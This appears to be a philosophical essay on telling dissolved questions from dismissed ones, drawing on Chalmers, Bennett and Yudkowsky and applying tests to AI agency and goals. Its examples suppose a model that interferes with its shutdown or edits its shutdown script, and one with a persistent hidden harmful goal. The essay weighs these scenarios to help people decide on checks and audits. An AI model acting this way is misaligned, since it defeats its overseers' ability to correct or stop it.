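# How to tell whether a hard question has been dissolved or only dismissed, with tests applied to agency, goals and optimization

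## What it means to dissolve a question, answer it or dismiss it

Some philosophers try to dissolve certain questions instead of answering them. The stock example is whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. To dissolve a question is to explain the confusion in it and leave nothing that depended on it open, so that it no longer needs an answer. The idea comes from twentieth-century philosophy of language and mind, and researchers in artificial intelligence now also use it for questions such as whether a program is an agent or has a goal. A claim to have dissolved a question is hard to judge, because a question that someone has only dismissed can look settled for quite a while.

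Some people answer the tree question by picking a side: yes, the falling trunk makes a sound, or no, a sound needs a hearer. Others dismiss the dispute as pointless because both sides expect exactly the same observations, such as a broken trunk and a noise on any recorder left nearby. A third response, given in a short entry on the discussion site LessWrong, separates two meanings of "sound". The tree causes vibrations in the air but no experience of hearing. To dissolve the question, one also has to explain why it still seems open after the meanings are separated. Vibrations and hearing nearly always occur together, so people use one word for both, and they keep wondering whether the word applies even after they know everything about the vibrations and the absent listener.

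In *Dissolving the Question*, an essay for the same community, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) distinguishes three responses to a question: answering it, refuting it by proving that it is meaningless or contradicts itself, and dissolving it. He agrees with the people who call the tree dispute pointless but thinks they stop too early, because proving it pointless does not explain the psychological fact that people argued about it. Similarly, a philosopher who proves that free will does not exist must still explain what goes on in the head of someone who thinks they have it.

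Dismissing a question means setting it aside as meaningless, verbal or idle while something that depended on it is still open or unexplained. This is still dismissal even if everything said against the question is true. A question can also be both answered and dissolved. LessWrong suggests that the question of free will may have a firm answer as it stands and still need dissolving, because the answer alone does nothing to relieve the puzzlement.

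### Wittgenstein and Ryle

The metaphor goes back at least to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote in a typescript of the 1930s that philosophical problems dissolve like a lump of sugar in water. In an example from his *Philosophical Investigations*, somebody asks, without further explanation, whether an object is composite. Wittgenstein replies that it depends on what one means by "composite", and he calls this reply a rejection of the question. His remedy is to bring the word back to the everyday settings where people know how to use it. He compared such methods to therapies, and De Mesel (2015), in *On Wittgenstein's Comparison of Philosophical Methods to Therapies*, argues that many readers have made too much of the comparison. Wittgenstein qualified it with "as it were", and he did not think that questions are literally illnesses. He also thought that treatment removes particular questions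 while the urge to misunderstand language stays. Yudkowsky, by contrast, takes any lingering dissatisfaction as a sign that the work is unfinished.

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) traces one large family of confused questions to what he calls category mistakes. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, then asks where the University is. The visitor is treating the University as one more item beside the colleges, when it is the way all of these are organized. Ryle's main target was Descartes's picture of the mind as a second thing alongside the body. He noted that the category mistakes worth a theorist's time are made by people who use the concepts well in familiar situations. He also insisted that exposing such a myth puts the facts in the right category without denying them. A guide who told the visitor that there is no University would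 be dismissing the question with a false answer.

### Presupposition, and correcting a question

A question can go wrong by presupposing something false, and logicians have defined presupposition exactly. Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, who worked out a logic of questions in the 1970s, said that a question presupposes a statement if and only if the statement's truth is logically necessary for the question to have a true answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* illustrates the definition with "Was there a quorum at the meeting?". Both direct answers, that there was a quorum and that there was none, require that the meeting occurred. Someone who replies "The meeting did not take place" denies this presupposition. That reply is called a corrective answer, and most theorists do not count it as a direct one.

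Correcting a question ends it and usually replaces it with another. Falbo, in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, gives the example "Is Toronto in Italy, or in France?" No direct answer is true. "Toronto is in Canada" corrects the question and fully answers a related one, "Where is Toronto?"

The falling tree does not quite fit this pattern. Belnap and Steel distinguish a question from the sentence that expresses it. On that distinction, the tree sentence expresses two questions, one about vibration and one about hearing. Each has a true direct answer, yes for vibration and no for hearing, and neither has a false presupposition. The error is to suppose that the sentence expresses only one question. Someone who diagnoses a faulty question should therefore be able to say whether it rests on a falsehood, which calls for a fact, or is two questions, which calls for a distinction.

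Falbo argues that a question can be worth pursuing even if it rests on a false presupposition. Some philosophers hold that one should inquire into a question only if one knows that it has a true answer. Falbo's counterexample is Gertrude, who has good but misleading evidence that Bertrand Russell gave up smoking and wonders why he did. Russell never gave it up, but Gertrude may find that out by looking into the matter, which would leave her better off than before. Falbo therefore proposes the weaker rule that one should not inquire into a question if it is rational to be sure that doing so won't improve what one knows or understands. So merely suspecting a false presupposition is no reason to stop, since inquiry is often how people find the mistake.

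### Dismissivism

The philosopher Karen Bennett has sorted the ways in which people brush questions aside. Her examples come from metaphysics, where philosophers dispute, for instance, whether tables exist or whether there are only particles arranged in the shape of a table. Bennett (2009), in a chapter of *Metametaphysics*, uses "dismissivism" for the view that something is deeply wrong with a dispute of this kind. Finding a question dull does not qualify. Bennett cannot get excited about the number of commas in Shakespeare's manuscripts, yet she does not doubt that there is a number. She separates three positions:

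1. Antirealism: there is no fact of the matter, and "there are tables" is neither determinately true nor determinately false.
2. Semanticism: the dispute is purely verbal, because the two sides give different meanings to "there are", to "table" or to "not".
3. Epistemicism: the sentence is true or false and the two sides mean the same by it, but there is little justification for believing either.

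The third is often put as "there is a fact but we cannot know it". Bennett claims, more cautiously, that the evidence for either side has run out so far. She argues that something close to this holds for the dispute about tables and for a related one about whether a clay statue and the lump of clay it consists of are two things or one. She does not extend the claim to metaphysics in general, because she thinks one has to examine each dispute in detail to see whether anything is wrong with it. Willard (2013), in *Game called on account of fog*, goes further and argues that, on the usual conception of how metaphysics works, every dispute about what exists will end in a draw. Brenner (2025), in *Against Dismissivism*, replies that such impasses are far less common.

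Bennett's term "dismissivist" is not a criticism, since a dismissivist may be correct and may have explained everything that needed explaining. But the three positions leave different work undone. Someone who says that a dispute is verbal still has to choose a meaning if the choice matters, and *Defending Substantivism about Disputes* points out that a dispute can lack substance in the philosophers' sense and still be important. Epistemicism cannot dissolve a question on which a decision depends, because whoever has to decide must still do so, now without hope of evidence.

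Two other moves are common outside philosophy journals. One is to redefine the word. Bennett imagines a man who uses "telephone" to mean leprechauns and therefore announces that there are no telephones. She uses the example to show that one side can be right even in a purely verbal dispute, since the man is misusing English. The example also illustrates dismissal by redefinition, because his announcement is true in his own vocabulary but doesn't help someone who needs to make a phone call.

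The other move is to explain the asker's motives. Yudkowsky describes someone who proves that nothing depends on the answer to the falling-tree question, then speculates that people argue about words because those who conceded used to lose status. That may be true, but it only suggests why people might be confused, without removing the confusion. It also doesn't show whether some prediction still depends on the question, because people with bad motives can ask good questions.

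### The vocabulary of agents

Most of the disputed questions about AI systems use a handful of words that come from ordinary talk about people.

An agent is a system that selects its actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A commuter who takes the bus when the train doesn't arrive is an agent in this sense. A goal is the outcome, or ranking of outcomes, that observers say a system directs its actions toward. The commuter's goal might be to reach the office by nine.

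A utility function assigns numbers to such a ranking, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The numbers matter most when outcomes are uncertain, because one can then multiply each outcome's number by its probability and add the results to get the expected utility of an action. Suppose the commuter gives 10 to arriving early, 8 to arriving on time and 0 to arriving late. A train that is certain to arrive on time is worth 8. A car with a 70 per cent chance of arriving early and a 30 per cent chance of arriving late is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so a commuter who maximizes expected utility takes the train.

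Optimization is a process that produces states ranking high on some measure, or states in a small target set, more often than chance would. For example, five numbered cards can be arranged in 120 orders, so shuffling puts them in ascending order about once in 120 tries. A player who sorts them gets that order every time.

The intentional stance is Daniel Dennett's name for a way of predicting what an object will do. In the passage that *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes, the predictor decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. The predictor then expects it to act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. People do this all the time. Someone who sees a neighbour look up at a black sky and turn back to her door predicts that she will come out again with an umbrella,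 without needing to know anything about her brain.

Dennett applied the recipe well beyond people. Stich (2011) explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* that any object counts as an intentional system if one can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming it is rational. Some computers therefore qualify, whether or not they really have thoughts or desires. Dennett held that belief is objective, not a fiction, but that an observer can detect it only by assuming rationality and seeing how well that predicts behaviour. More recently, *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* has argued that evaluators who judge large language models by their behaviour can hardly do without this strategy.

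### Deconfusion

AI researchers care about these words because they have to decide what to build and how to monitor it. Taylor and colleagues (2016) observed that naive attempts to specify a satisfactory objective for an AI system usually turn out to reward behaviour nobody intended. Part of the difficulty is technical, but some researchers suspected that the concepts themselves were also a problem.

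The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this suspicion the basis of a research programme, which it called "deconfusion". Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, defined the term as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. A ten-year-old hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity and asks what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. Georg Cantor's mathematics removes the puzzle. Two collections have the same size if their members pair off one to one. Adding eight items to the whole numbers doesn't change the collection's size, because one can pair the enlarged collection with the original by shifting every number along eight places. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single result, because taking infinitely many things from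 infinitely many can leave none, eight or infinitely many. A student who sees this has no question left about the step that gave 8 = 0.

Soares wanted the same for "optimization" and "aiming", and admitted that he could not yet explain either word without taking great care to avoid talking nonsense. He gave evolution as his reason for concern. Natural selection favoured genomes that spread, but it produced brains that pursue things merely correlated with spreading genes, so people enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that improve a score, and they might likewise end up with a system whose internal targets differ from the score. Whether a trained system has internal targets, and what having them would mean, therefore affects how one should train and monitor it. Soares had the same trouble with AlphaGo, a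 program that plays Go. It reasons about a board and not about the world, which seems to make it safer, but he could not say precisely what "reasoning about the real world" means.

Soares acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether such work succeeds, because one has to recognize progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from practical demonstrations. He guessed that most outsiders would see nothing of practical interest in it. He also listed remarks about AI risk from the 1990s that now sounded confused to him, including the suggestion that intelligence is an incoherent concept, though the people who suggested this presumably thought they were clearing up a confusion.

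Three tests help to judge a claim of this kind. No single author states them as a set.

1. Once one accepts the account, does any prediction, or any choice about how to build, train, monitor or use a system, still depend on the question? (This adapts David Chalmers's proposal, in his work on verbal disputes, to ban the disputed word and see what disagreement survives.)
2. Does the account explain why the question seemed pressing, as Yudkowsky requires when he asks for a step-by-step description of how the mind produces the confusion?
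3. Does the account hold in new cases, which played no part in forming it and for which its proponents fixed the verdict beforehand, much as the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos asked revised theories to predict novel facts?

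## Checking which predictions and decisions still depend on the question

People who ask whether a model has a goal usually want to know something else, such as what it will do when nobody is watching or whether they can safely leave it unsupervised. The first test is whether an account of the original question also answers these other questions. The idea goes back to the pragmatists. In a passage reprinted in *Introduction to William James*, James proposed to settle metaphysical disputes by tracing what practical difference it would make if one side rather than the other were right. If nobody can trace any difference, he wrote, "all dispute is idle".

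The test takes three steps:

1. Before reading the account, list the predictions and choices that people hoped an answer would settle.
2. Accept the whole account for the sake of the test.
3. Go through the list and mark every item that is still undetermined.

Suppose a company lets a model write and run code on its servers, and its engineers wonder whether the model wants to keep running. They list two things that depend on the answer: whether it will interfere when they try to shut it down, and whether they should let it edit the shutdown script. Somebody then persuades them of goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals only classifies patterns of behaviour. They now think of "wants" as shorthand for a pattern, but they still don't know whether the model will interfere, and they still have to decide about the script. Someone asking whether the falling tree makes a sound, by contrast,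 might have listed whether a recorder would pick anything up and whether anyone had an experience of hearing. Separating the two meanings of "sound" leaves neither item open.

The second step separates the complaint that an account is false from the complaint that it is true but insufficient. Only the latter matters here. An account can also add to the list. Suppose someone says that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame, meaning prior choices such as where to draw the system's boundary. If a listed prediction or decision depends on the frame, the choice of frame becomes a new item on the list.

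People have to write the list before they hear the account, because the account can change what they remember asking. Once the engineers have heard that goals are patterns of behaviour, they may recall their question as one about the meaning of "want". The account answers that question well, and the engineers overlook the shutdown script. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, recommends the same order for sharpening a concept, starting with the conditions that the result should meet. He admits that these are often difficult to write down in advance and typically take continuous refinement. People may therefore add to the list or correct it later, but they should not delete an item just because the account fails to settle it.

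### Banning the disputed word

An item such as "Will the model act on its goals?" doesn't help on the list because it contains the disputed word. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to remove such words, which he calls the method of elimination.

He developed it for verbal disputes, and his main example comes from James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side, always facing him. Everybody agrees about how the man and the squirrel move, but not about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it.

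In many cases nobody can state the two meanings so neatly, and Chalmers's method does not require it. It goes as follows:

1. Ban the suspect word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, where the new disagreement is part of the old one and is not itself verbal.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a real dispute close by. If there is none, the dispute was wholly verbal, apart from one kind of exception.

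Two people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can stop using the word and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. They would find it much harder to name a remaining disagreement if they were arguing about whether Pluto is a planet.

The new disagreement must be part of the old one, which rules out irrelevant disputes. For Chalmers, this means roughly that if reasonable parties came to agree that the new sentence was true, they would agree that the old one was true, and likewise for false. He also excludes cases where settling the new disagreement would settle the old one only by settling what the banned word means. Suppose two astronomers disagree about whether scientific usefulness should govern their terminology. Resolving that might end their argument about Pluto, but only because they would then agree on how to use "planet".

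Chalmers has a variant for questions of the form "What is X?", called the subscript gambit. Suppose one party says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and the other says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They stop saying "freedom" and call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. They may then find that they disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which is a clearer dispute than the original one. If they instead agree on all such questions, for example that freedom₁ brings a weaker kind of responsibility and that freedom₂ would be more valuable, their dispute about the nature of freedom was probably verbal.

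A stubborn party may still ask which of the two is really freedom. Chalmers answers that this is now a question about how people use a word. He considers a prize that pays out only if the man goes round the squirrel. Once everyone agrees how the man moved, the judges need only find out what "go round" means. A dispute over the exact location of one particle is normally just as pointless, but if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on that location, research into English would not settle the dispute.

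The same comparison shows why a verbal question can still have practical consequences. A court may have to decide what counts as "marriage" or "murder" under the law even when nobody disputes the facts. Chalmers adds, in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, that applying a word such as "torture" to an act affects how a community treats it. So if a company has signed a contract not to deploy "autonomous agents", the question of whether its product is an agent stays on the list. The company can settle it by reading the contract and perhaps asking a lawyer, without a theory of agency.

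Chalmers suggests writing the rest of the list in terms of roles. For belief, we would ask what we want it to do in a theory, such as which behaviour it should explain, rather than what it is. We would then look for states that fill that role. Several states may each fill part of it, and he thinks it matters little which of them we call belief.

Elimination looks for disagreements between people, so it can miss an item that the first test should catch. Cohnitz repeats an example in which an American says that more than seven billion people live on Earth. A German speaker denies it because he takes "billion" to mean a million million, as *Billion* does in German. Their dispute is verbal, but how many people live on Earth is a real factual question. The example comes from Brendan Balcerak Jackson's *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness* (2014), which treats merely verbal disputes as defective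 discourse of a kind. Chalmers likewise says that the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another pair. Finding that a particular dispute is merely verbal therefore does not show that the question itself was empty.

People can also agree because they are equally ignorant. Two of the company's engineers might argue about whether the model "has a goal", then stop using the word and find that they agree on everything else, including a 30 per cent chance that the model will interfere with a shutdown. Their argument was only about the word, but they still don't know whether the model will interfere.

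### Where no neutral vocabulary is left

Chalmers's method has an exception for words so basic that nobody can restate the dispute without them. Speakers of a language whose only predicate is "tall" could disagree about somebody's height, but if they banned "tall" they would have no words left for the disagreement. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion.

Chalmers thinks it also happens in English. A follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, disagree about which acts are right. They ban "right" and find that they disagree about what people ought to do. If they then ban "ought", they may agree on every non-moral fact about an act and have no words left to state their disagreement. Two people who disagree about whether mice are conscious can ban "conscious", then "experience", then "something it is like to be a mouse", until they run out of words too. Chalmers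 concludes that these disputes have reached bedrock. He does not think they are verbal, even though banning words no longer uncovers a further disagreement.

Chalmers says that people can only rarely claim that a dispute is bedrock, though anyone with a weak case might be tempted to. If two people agree on everything they can say about an object without using "car" or its cognates, but still disagree about whether it is a car, their dispute is plainly verbal.

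Cohnitz objects that Chalmers's method would make many philosophical disputes almost automatically immune to the charge of being verbal, because they are typically about fundamental matters and so involve fundamental terms. He uses Chalmers's example of two apples on a table, where humans count two objects and Martians count three because they also count the pair. The two sides could agree to speak of "h-objects" and "m-objects", but Cohnitz imagines that this does not help. The human still insists that there really are no m-objects, and the Martian still insists that the two apples are not all the objects there. Each has a different basic concept of existence and cannot acquire the other's. Chalmers's method counts this as a substantive dispute. Cohnitz thinks that they are only talking past each other, in what he calls a deep conceptual disagreement, and that neither is in a position to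 find this out.

Neither Chalmers nor Cohnitz has a way to tell from inside a dispute whether it is verbal or the vocabulary has run out. Chalmers says that when the method finds nothing, this must be determined independently. Cohnitz says that anyone who thinks disputes about existence are merely conceptual will need evidence from elsewhere. Chalmers also admits that he has no conclusive argument against people who reject the idea of bedrock and think that words form a web with no privileged stopping point. So when elimination stalls, it supports neither the claim that the question has gone away nor the claim that it is deep. The items therefore stay on the list, and a laboratory that wanted to know whether mice are conscious in order to decide about pain relief still has that decision to make.

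### "Is it a disease?"

Scott Alexander's LessWrong essay *Diseased thinking* (2010) works through a case in which dropping the word "disease" helps a lot. Sandy is severely obese. Her husband says she should stop overeating and go to the gym. Her doctor says obesity is mainly genetic and recommends a pill and a talk with a surgeon. They then argue about whether obesity is a disease, as others argue about alcoholism or depression.

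Alexander lists six features that people expect of a disease:

- It has a biological cause.
- It is involuntary.
- It is rare.
- It is unpleasant.
- It is discrete, so that people either clearly have it or clearly don't.
- Doctors treat it with things like drugs or radiation.

Cancer has all six. Obesity arguably has the first, fourth and last, more or less, but it is hard to argue that it has the others. Alexander thinks that once you know this, there is no further fact about whether obesity is really a disease.

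If he had stopped there, he would have dismissed the question, because Sandy's family still has things to decide. But he also asks what people use the word for. They use it to decide whether someone deserves sympathy or blame, and whether that person may properly seek medical treatment. He then answers both questions without using the word. On blame, he would condemn a condition if condemnation makes it rarer by enough to be worth the hurt feelings, and otherwise sympathize. Shouting at cancer patients does not shrink their tumours, while telling a lazy person to get up and work may have some effect. On treatment, he thinks people should be free to use whatever works. Drugs can have side effects, cost too much or cause dependence, but these concerns apply to any drug for any condition.

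Some people object that an easy cure keeps patients from learning personal responsibility. Alexander replies that if they really thought this lesson mattered more than freedom from addiction, they should support addicting schoolchildren to heroin so the children could learn it by quitting.

Alexander leaves two questions open. The first is whether blaming people makes them thinner. His rule can't be applied without an answer, which he says may vary with the person, who is blaming them and what other treatments are available. The second is moral. The rule assumes that people's actions have entirely biological causes and that only the consequences of blame can justify it, a philosophy he acknowledges most of humanity would reject. Someone who thinks people deserve blame for what they freely choose will still want to know whether Sandy could have chosen otherwise. For that reader, Alexander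 has replaced "Is it a disease?" with a clearer question about free choice and desert, which may well be impossible to dissolve further.

### Putting a number on what remains

Decision theorists have a measure of how much a choice depends on a question, called the value of information. It compares how well people can expect to do if they choose now with how well they can expect to do if they learn the answer first. Robert van Rooij, a philosopher of language, sets out a version of it in *Comparing Questions and Answers*. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a question Q is

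VOI(Q) = Σ P(q) × max EU(a | q) − max EU(a)

Here q is a possible answer, P(q) is its probability and a is an available action. EU(a) is the expected utility of an action given what is known now, and EU(a | q) is its expected utility after learning that q is the answer. The first term is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times the expected utility of the best action given that answer. The second term is the expected utility of the best action when choosing without learning the answer.

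The value of information is never negative, because a person who learns the answer can always ignore it. Van Rooij points out that it is zero only if no answer would change the person's decision. A set of Stanford slides, *Value-of-Information*, states the converse, that information has no value if it will not change the decision. We can therefore give James's word "idle" an exact meaning by calling a question idle for a decision when its value of information for that decision is zero.

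In an example with invented numbers, a company thinks there is a 0.3 probability that its new model has a persistent unwanted goal, meaning the model will keep steering toward some harmful outcome across many situations. The company can use the model with or without checks. Checks take time and money but prevent the harm.

| | No unwanted goal (probability 0.7) | Unwanted goal (probability 0.3) | Expected utility |
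|---|---|---|---|
| Use without checks | 10 | −40 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5 |
| Use with checks | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the company has to choose now, it should use checks and expect 5. If it could learn the answer first, it would skip the checks when there was no unwanted goal, for 10, and use them when there was one, for 5. Before learning the answer, it can therefore expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. The difference of 3.5 is how much still depends on the question.

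Suppose a philosopher tells the company that goals are only patterns of behaviour. The company can accept this and rewrite the column headings to say that the model will or will not keep steering toward the harmful outcome. The value is still 3.5 unless the philosopher also gives the company a reason to change the probabilities or the payoffs.

An engineer, however, could make the answer irrelevant to this decision without saying anything about goals. If she made the checks so cheap that using them was worth 10 whatever the answer, the company would always use them, and the value of knowing the answer would fall to zero. That would be a good result, but she would not have explained any confusion. The question might still matter for another decision, such as whether to train the next model in the same way, so one has to work out the value separately for each decision on the list.

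The figure of 3.5 assumes a certain answer, and real tests are less reliable. Suppose an audit gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of models without an unwanted goal. If it detects 90 per cent of unwanted goals, the same arithmetic makes it worth 1.8. If it detects only 70 per cent, it is worth nothing, because even after a clean result the chance of an unwanted goal would be 12.5 per cent and the company would do better to keep the checks. The question would still matter in that case, because the company would gain 3.5 from a certain answer even though it lacks a good enough test.

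### Questions on which no decision turns

Many people care about questions that will never affect what they do, and it would be odd to call all of these questions confused. Chalmers mentions the question of whether the number of odd digits among the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi is odd or even. Hardly anyone has a use for the answer, but the question makes sense. A value of zero therefore only justifies leaving a question alone while making a particular decision.

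Van Rooij also describes a measure that ignores stakes and counts only how much uncertainty an answer removes. Learning how a fair coin landed gives one bit of information. For a coin that lands heads three times in four, the average is about 0.81 bits, because the result is easier to guess. These figures are the same whether or not anybody has bet on the coin. Van Rooij uses an example to show that this measure cannot replace the one based on utility. John is secretly in love with Mary and will go to a party only if she goes. Whether she would welcome his advances has no bearing on how likely she is to be there, so on the uncertainty measure the question is irrelevant to his choice, even though it obviously matters to him.

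For this reason, the list in the first step should include predictions and explanations as well as choices. Mathematicians were not facing a decision when they worked out what a limit is, but Chalmers counts their work as real progress because the concept has so many uses in mathematics, such as defining derivatives and continuous functions.

Chalmers does not extend this to questions left over from a verbal dispute, such as whether Pluto is a planet. He argues that once people know all the other facts about Pluto and how astronomers use the word "planet", a true belief about whether Pluto is one adds nothing significant to their understanding. Someone could still value that belief because they value every true belief for its own sake. Chalmers calls such values "fetishistic" and is strongly inclined to think they are objectively worse than his own, though he admits that he cannot settle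 this.

### How much an account has to settle

Defenders of an account may object that no account could pass this test if every unsettled prediction counted against it. For example, knowing the two meanings of "sound" does not tell anyone whether a particular tree has fallen.

A fairer standard requires an account to settle only the predictions that depend on whether the answer to the original question is "yes" or "no". The engineers may not know how much electricity their model will use next month, but they would make the same guess whether or not it wants to keep running, so the account need not settle this. But they would think the model more likely to interfere with a shutdown if it wanted to keep running. An account that does not settle whether it will interfere leaves part of their question open.

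By this standard, the objection to Alexander is weaker than it first seemed. Even if people often drew conclusions about blame from the word "disease", calling obesity one would not have shown whether blame makes people thinner, so Sandy's husband would have had to find that out anyway.

A defender of the dissolution can also claim that the question was always too confused for either answer to support a prediction. That may be right, but it needs evidence for each prediction or decision. If engineers had predicted shutdown behaviour better than chance by sorting models into those with and without a goal, someone who wants them to drop the word "goal" must give them another way to predict it equally well, or show that they had only been lucky.

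## Checking whether the account explains why the question seemed pressing

Even when no prediction or decision depends on a question any longer, people may go on feeling that it must have an answer. The second test is whether the account explains how they came to feel this. In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky separates three things that people offer as explanations of a confusion:

- That people are confused. A philosopher proves, for example, that the idea of free will contradicts itself.
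- Why it paid them to be confused. On one such story, hunter-gatherers who believed in free will had a sunnier outlook and so left more descendants.
- How the confusion arises. Somebody describes, step by step, what goes on in a mind that produces it.

Yudkowsky accepts only an explanation of how the mind makes the question seem pressing. He calls the hunter-gatherer story bogus, but even if it were true, it would not explain how the mind does this. Similarly, the fact that animals eat better if they can spot ripe fruit does not explain how an eye distinguishes red from green.

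He asks for something like a "stack trace", the list of nested steps a program was running when it failed, which programmers use to find the step that went wrong. None of the steps can itself be confusing. Someone who says that people believe in free will because "the self is aware of its own freedom" has named a step as puzzling as the original question.

Yudkowsky's sketch of how people come to argue about words meets this condition fairly well. He imagines a simple neural network in which outer units stand for observable features and a central unit stands for the category. For Pluto, the outer units would represent its size, shape and orbit, and the central unit would represent "planet". The central unit is a useful shortcut because it lets the network guess one feature from another. Once astronomers know all the features, every outer unit has a fixed value, but the central unit may still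 hover between on and off. Yudkowsky suggests that this is what an unanswered question feels like. He says that he is speaking metaphorically and that real brains are surely far more complex, so the sketch is only a hypothesis about the mechanism.

### Free will and the chess program

Yudkowsky assigned free will to his readers as homework and gave his own answer in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), which begins with simple planning programs. A chess program is an equally good example, and the AI researcher David McAllester had already used one in *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005). McAllester thought it fair to say that such a program "considers options" and "evaluates consequences".

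Suppose the program's king is in check and there are three legal moves. It can take the attacking bishop with its queen, block the attack with a knight or move the king. It then does the following:

1. It lists the three moves and treats each as one that it can play.
2. It works out what would follow from each. Taking the bishop gains 3 points but loses the queen, worth 9, for a total of −6. Blocking loses the knight, for −3. Moving the king loses nothing, for 0.
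3. It compares the totals and moves the king.

The program is deterministic, so it will move the king rather than take the bishop every time it is given this position with the same settings. But it still had to evaluate that capture, because it had to work out the consequences to determine that the move was bad. Until the program finishes, it has no record of which move it will make. Yudkowsky makes the general point that nobody can save computing power by writing a decision program that goes straight to the only action it can output.

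Yudkowsky thinks that human brains plan in a similar way, and that the label "can be played" feels from the inside like being able to do something. He adds that people mistake what their brains represent for a feature of the world. Someone choosing between two jobs therefore feels that both futures really exist. When they hear that physics determines everything, they take this to mean that only one action is possible, which seems to contradict that feeling.

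The contradiction depends on two meanings of "could". "He could jump off the cliff" may mean that he would go over the edge if he chose to jump, or that there is some chance he will do it. The first can be true even when the second is false, because his brain may never lead him to choose to jump. To show how easily people confuse the two meanings, Yudkowsky compares "I could have a heart attack at any time" with "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to".

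This explains why people feel that they have several options, but not everything that puzzles them about free will. Some philosophers say that a free person must be the ultimate source of their choices, so that nothing in their past, such as the initial state of their brain, fully determined those choices. The chess program doesn't explain why anyone would think so, and Yudkowsky discusses this idea separately in *The Ultimate Source*. In *Thou Art Physics* he discusses another source of trouble, a mental picture in which "me" and "physics" compete to determine the future, and replaces it with one in which the person is part of physics. A commenter complained that the question had been about free will, and that the new picture neither affirmed nor denied it. Yudkowsky had only promised to explain how the debate arises, but the complaint is fair if someone still needs the answer to decide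 whom to blame.

One step also needs more work, because it is not obvious why a label in a planning process should feel like anything. A cautious version of the account would claim only that people whose brains use such labels come to judge and say "I can do either". That would be enough to explain the debate, which consists of what people judge and say.

### The meta-problem of consciousness

Philosophers have tried the same approach on consciousness. The "hard problem" is to explain why processes in the brain come with experience, so that there is something it is like to see red or have a toothache. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, asks instead why people think there is a hard problem, and calls this the meta-problem. Solving it means explaining judgements and remarks such as "I can't see how consciousness could be physical". These are behaviour, so psychologists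 and neuroscientists should in principle be able to explain them by their usual methods, even if nobody can explain experience.

Chalmers uses the meta-problem to challenge theories of consciousness, and analytic functionalism does especially badly. Analytic functionalists hold that mental words are defined by what a state does, so "pain" might mean a state that injury causes and that makes people wince. Wondering whether another person is really in pain would then mean wondering whether they have a state of that kind, which few people worry about. Chalmers cites Thomas Nagel's 1970 objection that this leaves it "a complete mystery" why the problem of other minds has ever bothered anyone.

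Illusionists face a harder version of the demand. They hold that consciousness is, or involves, an illusion that arises when people introspect. Keith Frankish, who named the view, calls the task of explaining this illusion the "illusion problem". François Kammerer raises the further problem of why people find illusionism so hard to accept. People readily agree that a coin never vanished once they learn how a conjuror hid it, but they usually go on believing that their toothache hurts even after learning how a brain might misrepresent its own states. An illusionist therefore has to explain why the belief persists as well as how it begins.

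Chalmers thinks illusionists can dissolve the hard problem only if they deny that anyone feels pain. If they say only that pain seems non-physical but isn't, they still have to explain why certain physical processes hurt. He rejects the denial because he thinks it is obvious that people feel pain. He still considers the denial coherent, because an illusion can be a false judgement rather than an experience.

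Whether an account explains why the question seemed pressing also depends on who finds it pressing. *No Problem* (2019) disputes Chalmers's assumption that "we" think there is a problem of consciousness, and adds a cross-cultural study to the evidence against it. The study extends work by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, who found in 2010 that ordinary people are much more willing to say that a robot can see red than that it can feel pain. They concluded that most people have no single category of conscious experience that covers both. Chalmers is neutral on that, but he thinks people do have concepts of particular experiences, such as feeling pain, and that these are enough to produce the puzzle. He agrees that only experiments can show how widespread the puzzlement is. If only philosophers felt it, we would want an explanation that mentioned their training, because a mechanism found in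 every human brain would not explain why other people didn't feel it.

### The debunking argument

People who can explain why others believe something are often tempted to conclude that the belief is unfounded. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Chalmers sets out the version for consciousness in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some correct explanation of why people believe that they are conscious is independent of consciousness.
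2. If a correct explanation of that kind exists, people are not justified in believing that they are conscious.
3. Therefore people are not justified in believing it.

Others have argued the same way about gods and morality. If natural selection would have given people the same moral beliefs whether or not there were any moral truths, those beliefs would be correct only by luck.

Whether premise 2 is plausible depends on what "independent" means. A neuroscientist could explain Anna's belief that there is a table in front of her by describing her brain, without mentioning tables. The same brain activity could occur without a table, as in a vivid dream. Her belief is still justified, because a table did cause the activity. So premise 2 is not plausible if "independent" means only that the explanation leaves consciousness out, or that the same processes could have occurred without it. It becomes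 plausible if "independent" means that consciousness neither causes nor makes up any part of the process, but then a purely neural explanation of what people say about consciousness does not establish premise 1.

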